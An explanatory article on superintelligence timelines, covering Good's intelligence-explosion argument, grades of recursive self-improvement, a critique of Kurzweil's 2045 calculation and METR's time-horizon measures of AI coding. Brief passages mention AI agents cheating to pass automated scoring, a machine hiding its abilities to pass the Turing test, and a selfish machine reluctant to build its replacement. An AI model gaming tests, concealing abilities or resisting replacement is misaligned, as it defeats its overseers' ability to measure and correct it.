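# Superintelligence timelines, the 2045 projection and recursive self-improvement

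## What is being forecast: superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and the year 2045

A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, and forecasts of its arrival rest on two different arguments. The first extrapolates the growth of computing power over many decades. Its best-known result is 2045, the year the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gives for what he calls the singularity. The second argument gives much earlier dates, some only a few years away. AI already does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. The argument is that if AI comes to do the rest of their research as well, each generation of systems will build a better one sooner than the last did.

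People use the main terms of this debate loosely and often confuse them. Much of the disagreement over dates is about which event each date refers to.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though writers differ over which person they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the median human on most cognitive tasks as its standard. It adds that the first such system will be superhuman at many things from the start, because existing models already are. "Human-level" therefore describes the point at which a system's weaker abilities reach the level of an ordinary person's.

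Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions from across the field. One requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". Another requires a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organizations instead of individuals. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times faster. Without the 2010 cutoff, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem, so they would never be outperformed.

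All of these definitions require breadth. AlphaGo beats people at the board game Go and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither is a superintelligence. A system can also be far better than people at one kind of programming and still not qualify. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a recurring test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52-fold. Yet Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

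### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than almost all of modern AI. The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, put it briefly in a report of 1959: once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version that everyone cites comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Taken apart, it runs like this:

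1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

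Good did not write out the fourth step, but the philosopher Toby Ord makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The argument depends mostly on this step. If we accept the definition, it is hard to deny that the machine could design a better machine. But the definition doesn't specify how much better the new machine would be, how long the work would take or how many experiments it would need. If each round brings a smaller gain than the last, or takes longer, the process may gradually stop. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument about rates in that passage.

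Good also starts the process with a machine that is already far more intelligent than any person. The present-day argument starts it much earlier, with systems that are better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others. This makes the start easier to believe, but it also means that the parts people still do can slow the whole process for some time.

### Recursive self-improvement, with and without an explosion

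Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which in turn do that work better. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it for any degree of this process, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. Writers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

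The word "self" is also unclear, and Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly it refers to in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a skeptical commentary. Good (1962) had already noted that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. AI companies today mostly build replacements. For example, people use one Claude model to help make the next, which is a separate system. The distinction matters little for capability forecasts, which concern how good the newest system is and how soon it arrives.

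An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating through advances that would once have taken many years. AI can help build AI without causing one. Salvaggio reports an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's models gained in one year what would earlier have taken two, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speedup. METR attaches substantial uncertainty to this estimate. Salvaggio is even warier, because Anthropic commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace only makes the trend steeper, whereas an explosion would require each speedup to cause another.

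Superintelligence does not strictly require recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes: making present systems much larger, finding a new paradigm, and combining very many AI agents into a collective.

### Two meanings of "singularity", and a third

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that computers or large networks might become superhumanly intelligent, or that people might do so through close links with computers or through biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good, whom Vinge quotes, had thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within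 the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period rather than the arrival of a first machine. Around 2045, he expects machine intelligence to transform human capability too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He derives that date mainly from the falling price of computation. He expects human-level AI much earlier, and has predicted since 1999 that it will arrive by 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). On his timetable, a singularity in Vinge's sense could therefore come well before 2045.

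"Singularity" has a different meaning in mathematics, where it is a point in time at which a quantity in an equation goes to infinity. Some models of self-improvement have such a point. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the real quantity to become infinite, since some limit would stop the process first.

### How a frontier model is made, and where AI labor enters

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out more or less random. During training, a computer uses them to predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this across an enormous body of writing. Later the model attempts problems, many in programming or mathematics. An automatic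 check scores each attempt, and further adjustments make successful attempts more likely. Training compute is the total amount of calculation these steps require.

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. They put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, which means that reaching a given level of performance takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Multiplying the three factors gives about elevenfold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to tenfold. Each factor is uncertain, and they mention another estimate that algorithmic efficiency alone improves sixfold a year.

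Better algorithms come from experiments. Someone has an idea, such as a different mix of training data. An engineer writes the code, and the team trains one small model with the change and one without it. If the advantage holds up at larger sizes, the change goes into the next big training run. Most progress in efficiency comes from many small gains like this.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divide AI research and development between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and assemble data. AI has been used mainly for the engineers' tasks. One company employee at the workshop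 described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. The scientists' work depends more on research taste, which is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at judging which results to trust.

AI labor can replace the hours worked by both groups, but it does not by itself supply the chips needed for experiments, and AI workers also need chips to run.

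### Grades of self-improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, nearly three quarters of them posted in 2026. They rightly object that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are applied to work with very different aims. They sort methods by what the system improves and who checks the improvement.

In modest forms of self-improvement, a system drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and rewrites it. The model does not change, so any benefit ends with the session. Often there is no benefit. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

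When AI assists human researchers, the results reach the next model, but a person reviews each change first. A researcher asks for a piece of code, reads it and decides whether to use it. The survey's term for this is human-in-the-loop.

AI can also run research under human direction. Anthropic describes a project in which people chose an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rubric, and a team of Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call human-on-the-loop, where an automatic signal shows whether a change helped, and people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy.

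In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements with no human review. Anthropic's timeline of AI development dates this stage "20XX?".

If a system works without people but cannot change the test it is trying to pass, Chen and colleagues would call that bounded self-refinement. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, a more radical possibility, begins when the system also changes the test, meaning its own standard of what counts as better. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind, with a human auditing the results, and only 139 fall into the category of AI doing AI research. A paper about "self-improving AI" is thus rarely about what Good had in mind. The count is weaker evidence about the leading companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish.

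### Three milestones

Because "human-level" can mean many things, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the term and predicts narrower events. Its forecasts come up often in the debate over dates, so the exact definitions matter.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | AI coders alone, on 5% of the company's compute, match its human coders working without AI |
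| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | An Automated Coder that also, on 1% of the compute, has the research taste of a staff whose every member equals the top researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

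A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder by comparison with engineers who have no AI. A company could therefore pass this milestone and keep every engineer, because people and AI together might still do better than AI alone. A Superhuman AI Researcher need not be any good at law or medicine. When the group says "AGI", it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a far higher bar than the median-human standard of Genewein and colleagues. Superintelligence comes later still. The group requires its lead over the best humans to be twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

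### The chain behind the early dates

The case for superintelligence within years depends on a series of milestones. First, AI takes over coding, so that engineers' time no longer limits how quickly a company can try out ideas. It then takes over research, which requires research taste as well as fast programming. Better algorithms then produce a more capable AI researcher, or let more copies of the same one run on the same chips, so the next improvements come sooner. Finally, this feedback has to speed up progress more than other factors slow it down, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments take chips, electricity and time.

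Any of these steps could fail to lead to the next. A company with an Automated Coder might find that its research had always been limited by computing power for experiments, so automating the programming helps only a little. AI might do all the research and still run into diminishing returns. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe split roughly into those who expected rapid progress toward very advanced systems and those who expected a slower climb and an early plateau. Some observers regard AI in the laboratory as an ordinary tool, like the spreadsheet that replaced paper. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the intelligence explosion stalls until the company acquires more compute.

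## How Kurzweil derived the year 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil compares the computing power the world produces in a year with the combined computing power of all human brains. He dates the singularity to when a year's production reaches about a billion times the brains' capacity. The date is therefore a hardware forecast, and it doesn't depend on how skilled AI systems are at research or anything else.

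### The calculation

The unit is calculations per second (cps), and every figure is a round power of ten.

1. One human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ cps, or ten quadrillion.
2. Ten billion people, somewhat more than are alive today, have about 10²⁶ cps between them.
3. Computing gets exponentially cheaper. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps.
4. The world spends about $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
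5. A year's new hardware therefore provides 10²⁶ × 10⁹ = 10³⁵ cps.
6. Dividing by the 10²⁶ cps of all human brains gives 10⁹, a billion.

The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), reconstructs the argument in nearly the same steps and finds the choice of a billion hard to explain. Kurzweil makes a similar calculation for the early 2030s, when he expects a year's production to at least equal all human brains. He says this is not yet the singularity because it doesn't expand human intelligence profoundly enough, but AI Impacts sees no clear reason why it wouldn't. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the book's twentieth anniversary, also notes that Kurzweil never explains why he chose a billion rather than a million or a trillion. At the pace of growth he assumes, a million would have given a date around 2037 and a trillion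 around 2052.

The multiplication is correct, but Kurzweil gives several values for some of the inputs. In his main projection, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain by 2025. He moves that date up to about 2020 by including specialized chips and the idle capacity of networked computers. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix, gives 2023. It also projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps in 2049 instead of the mid-2040s, and it puts spending on computing at already $1 trillion a year, compared with $100 billion in the main text. None of these discrepancies moves the date by more than about five years.

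Going from 10¹⁶ cps in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045 means about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. The dates in the appendix imply nearly the same pace, but one figure in the main text does not fit it. Kurzweil writes that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, and reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 from there would require a doubling roughly every five months. His alternative figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps with specialized chips and borrowed capacity, is much closer to the nine-month pace.

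### The law of accelerating returns

The forecast of falling prices rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns: each advance in a technology makes the next one easier. The appendix has a simple mathematical version. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

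V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. He then adds that the resources people devote to computing also grow exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by those resources, and the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. In his data, computing power took three years to double early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle of it and one year by 2005. The curve he fits to the data is:

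cps for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 10¹⁶ cps for 2023 and about 10²⁶ cps for 2049. For 2045, it gives only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, about one-fortieth of what the main calculation requires.

This model includes a feedback loop, since better computers help people design better computers. But Kurzweil fitted the curve to a century in which people did the designing, and it has no term for AI taking over the work, though he expects that to happen. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) describes machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles until unenhanced people can't follow, and says that this "will mark the Singularity". When the imagined questioner asks for a date, he answers with 2045 and the billionfold comparison. Recursive self-improvement is therefore part of what he means by the singularity, but he doesn't use any estimate of its speed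 to work out the year.

The appendix briefly considers a model with faster feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square and becomes infinite at a definite time, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil rejects this model because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the double exponential matches his data.

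### What he expects in 2029 and in 2045

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for human-level AI is separate from his calculation for 2045. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means that judges exchanging text messages with the computer and with people can't tell which is which. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps the date and mentions a bet on it with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because by then it would far exceed the best humans in most fields. According to the publisher's cover text, AI will become "superintelligent" during the 2030s. Some surveys of AI researchers have median forecasts near 2045, but those are for human-level AI.

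Kurzweil expects the change around 2045 to result from a merger between people and machines. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of the original book, he writes that no distinction will remain between human and machine. He is more specific about the method in the 2024 book, where he predicts that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects this to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

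Kurzweil thought machine intelligence would need software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which meant working out how each region processes information and writing programs that do the same. He noted that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, and in the 2005 question-and-answer piece he called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), machine self-improvement comes after this work, when the brain's methods run on far more powerful hardware. AI Impacts objects that he shows understanding of the software growing quickly in some sense, but never compares this growth with hardware's or measures it in years, so it's unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

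Developers built the leading AI models without first working out how the brain processes information. So although Kurzweil may well be right about 2029, it would be largely for a reason he didn't give in 2005.

### How much computing a brain does

The figure of 10¹⁶ cps comes from three estimates in the book, each of which starts with a small region of the brain that researchers think they understand.

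The best-known estimate is by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who looked at the layer of the retina that detects edges and motion. It makes about ten million detections a second. Moravec reckoned from his experience of building robot vision that each detection takes about a hundred computer instructions, which gives a billion instructions a second. He multiplied this by 75,000, because the whole brain weighs about that many times as much as this tissue, and got roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second. The second estimate starts from software by Lloyd Watts that locates the source of a sound. Human-level performance takes about 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps), and the brain regions responsible contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives around 10¹⁴ cps. The third estimate uses a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which needed 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ per neuron.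 The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so the total is 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil rounds up to 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

The agreement between these results, which he takes as support for the method, is weaker support than it looks because the examples all involve seeing, hearing or coordinating movement. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about the same amount of useful work per gram or per neuron. If planning and abstract reasoning need much more or much less computation, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Moravec notes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that his total allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate a real one.

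Counting connections between neurons gives higher numbers. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 100 firings a second to get 10¹⁷, then rounds down to 10¹⁶ because the brain rarely works at full capacity. Kurzweil's upper estimate assumes 10³ connections per neuron but 1,000 calculations each time a signal crosses one. The result is 10¹⁹ cps, and he thinks copying a particular person's mind might require that much. The plausible range therefore covers at least five orders of magnitude.

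Kurzweil replies that such errors hardly matter when growth is this fast. He says that if his estimate is a thousand times too low, the singularity comes only about eight years later, and if it's a billion times too low, about 21 years later. This is true on his curve, but the delay depends entirely on the doubling time. At the rate analysts have measured since 2023, a thousandfold underestimate would delay the singularity by about 17 years.

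### Whether computing power measures intelligence

We can infer little about intelligence from the number of calculations per second unless we know how well they are organized, as an example from Kurzweil's own book shows. He calculates that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock change state often enough to represent about 10⁴² calculations per second, ten million times the 10³⁵ he expects the world to produce in 2045. But as he explains, the rock's activity is random, and computation has to be organized to be useful. "A billion times more powerful than all human intelligence" means a billion times as many calculations. Nobody has shown that this would produce a billion times as many discoveries, or what such a comparison would mean.

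Economic statistics also give some reason for doubt. Letters from Prometheus reports that productivity in the United States grew by 36% between 1990 and 2004 but only by 18% between 2005 and 2019, although computing became enormously cheaper throughout. That was before AI could do much skilled work, so the pattern may not continue. Still, the slowdown shows that exponential growth in computing doesn't automatically speed up everything else.

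Leaving out software can also make 2045 too late, because Kurzweil's calculation doesn't include gains in algorithmic efficiency. If machines' capabilities are what matter, machines could transform human life long before anyone produces 10³⁵ cps in a year.

### How fast computing has become cheaper

Kurzweil's 2024 book says that a dollar by then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling every sixteen months, the same figure he gives elsewhere in the book. He concludes that "we have kept on schedule". But in 2005 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking, and his formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Letters from Prometheus points out that, by his own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had forecast.

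More recent measurements are even less favorable, with doubling times much longer than nine months. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Over a longer period, from 2006 to 2021, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on.

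According to Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ simple eight-bit calculations per second (cps) by the end of 2025. Kurzweil's estimate for one brain is nearly sixty times higher. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ cps in mid-2045. The figure in Kurzweil's calculation, 10²⁶ cps, is more than 200 million times higher than that.

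The table starts from the 2025 figure and gives the year in which a trillion dollars would buy a billion times the capacity of ten billion brains.

| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Brain at 10¹⁴ cps | Brain at 10¹⁶ cps | Brain at 10¹⁹ cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (pace implied by the 2005 book) | 2050 | 2055 | 2062 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil's 2024 figure) | 2069 | 2078 | 2091 |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2081 | 2092 | 2109 |
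| 2.3 years (slow end of Epoch AI's range) | 2100 | 2115 | 2138 |

Even if computing returned to the nine-month pace, Kurzweil's brain estimate would no longer give 2045, because computing has fallen behind his projection. At the growth rate he now reports, computing would reach his original threshold in the late 2070s.

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter does double every nine months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts its growth at 2.5-fold a year. This measure is closer to what Kurzweil is comparing, since he uses the world's whole production. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's accumulated AI computing capacity at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 3 × 10²² cps, or three million brains on Kurzweil's estimate. Companies bought most of this capacity in 2025, so a year's production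 is of the same order of magnitude. If production kept doubling every nine months, it would reach 10³⁵ cps in the late 2050s.

But much of this growth comes from companies spending more rather than from cheaper computing, and sustaining it requires spending to rise by about two thirds every year. The purchases in Epoch AI's data total almost $200 billion for 2025, and thirty more years of such growth would bring annual spending to thousands of times the size of today's world economy. Long before then, spending would have to stop rising so quickly, and production could grow only about as fast as computing gets cheaper. Limits on chip manufacturing and power supply may slow it sooner.

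### Whether the exponential can last

Kurzweil responds to people who expect the trend to end by arguing that it has already outlasted several technologies. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, as each technology reached its limits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expects three-dimensional circuits built from molecules to come next, and calculates that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to reach at least 10⁴² cps. He answers the objection that nobody can predict inventions by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behavior is very regular even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

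The physical limits are a long way off, but they don't determine how quickly engineers will approach them, and a projected date depends on that speed. Computing has continued to get exponentially cheaper since 2005, as Kurzweil predicted, but the evidence since then is largely against his claim that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

Critics also doubt that technological progress follows a general law of acceleration, with computing as one example. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, posted on an online forum, accuses him of including only the technologies that fit. Commenters listed aircraft speed, nuclear power, drug discovery and processor clock speed as technologies that had stalled or fallen short. One defender replied that clock speed is irrelevant because Kurzweil's argument concerns computing per dollar. That is a fair defense of the narrow claim about computing,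 but it doesn't support the broader claim that technological progress as a whole is accelerating.

Kurzweil supports that broader claim with a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, in which the gaps between events keep shrinking. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, objects that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale, not an exponential trend. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, and anyone who lists a few milestones from the distant past and many from the last century will get a similar line, whatever year they draw the chart.

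*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps 2045 but relies less on the original calculation. Letters from Prometheus notes that the new book still emphasizes computing per dollar but makes no numerical forecast of it. The predicted event has also changed somewhat, from a billion times all human intelligence to a millionfold extension of people's own minds, which is a much easier target. Extending one mind a millionfold takes 10²² cps on Kurzweil's estimate of the brain. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy this around 2060, and $1 million would buy it in the late 2040s, so the hardware could arrive roughly on time for a wealthy few. Connecting it to a living brain is harder, and trends in chip prices cannot predict when that will be possible.

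### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", and counted both groups to put his accuracy at 86%.

Independent scores are much lower. Letters from Prometheus reports two assessments by volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. In late 2012 they checked 172 claims Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, and judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague to decide. In 2020 they checked 105 of his claims about 2019, and found 24% true and 67% false. Much of the gap with his own score must come from the grading, since he and the volunteers judged largely the same predictions for 2009.

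These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Some of the successes were far from obvious in 1999, such as the sale of music and software without a physical copy. Many of the claims the volunteers had marked false in 2012 had come true by 2020. Kurzweil usually errs by expecting things too soon, especially when they depend on people adopting a technology and not just on its price. He was further off about medicine. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty.

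His forecasts for computing show the same tendency. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020, which has still not happened. Opinion on human-level AI, however, has moved toward his forecast of 2029. When he was drafting the 2024 book, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had reached 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026, which Kurzweil remarks put him among those who expect slow progress.

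## How much programming AI can do

The first step toward the early dates is AI taking over coding, and a good part of this has happened by late 2026. The strongest models often finish self-contained programming tasks that would take a professional a day or more, and Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic. The effect on a programming team's speed is much less certain, because the measures with the most impressive results leave out a lot of what programmers do.

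For some time the usual measure of programming ability was a percentage score on a fixed set of problems. In SWE-bench, a model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to saturating the benchmark in two years. They now score about as high as errors in the problems allow, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the top models. The percentages also never had a natural unit, so a rise from 40% to 60% doesn't measure how much more work a model could take on.

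### Measuring tasks in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring AI ability in units of time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. AI agents are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. METR (2025), the organization behind the paper, wrote in a blog post with the same title that task length matters because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

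METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two statisticians, counts 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

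Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. METR also looks for runs in which the agent got a passing score by cheating. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is how long the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the odds are four to one, so the horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), which is always shorter.

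A model's 80% time horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through both points has a β of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. On tasks of four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time.

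A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can still consistently succeed at some and fail at others. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a twelve-hour horizon means

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic says that horizons have recently doubled every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the recent pace, three doublings in a year would bring the horizon to 96 hours, or twelve eight-hour days. At the earlier pace, it would reach only about 39 hours. Anthropic's own models fit the faster pace, since the horizon of Opus 4.6 is eight times the hour and a half or so that Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a year before.

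The starting figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. After a year of doubling every four months, that range would become 42 to 528 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. But in January she predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by March this already felt much too low to her.

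The 12 hours are human working time. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person. The people METR timed came to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so somebody who already knew the code might need far less time. A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR has in mind something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they tried before.

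Most of a programmer's work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

The trend has held up better than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those figures are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested.

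Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Sonnet 3.7 had one of about ninety minutes a year later, so much of that rise was within this easier range. The eightfold rise to Opus 4.6 came after it, and is more impressive than it looks next to the earlier one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

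### Why the measure is running out

METR needs tasks that the best models still fail, and it has been running short of them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, generally finding values within the old margins of error. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already describes the new set as nearly saturated. If a model solves almost everything, its fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to locate the crossing. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

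Longer tasks are expensive to make. Timing four professionals on a two-week task means paying for eight weeks of work before any AI has tried it, and some of the professionals may fail.

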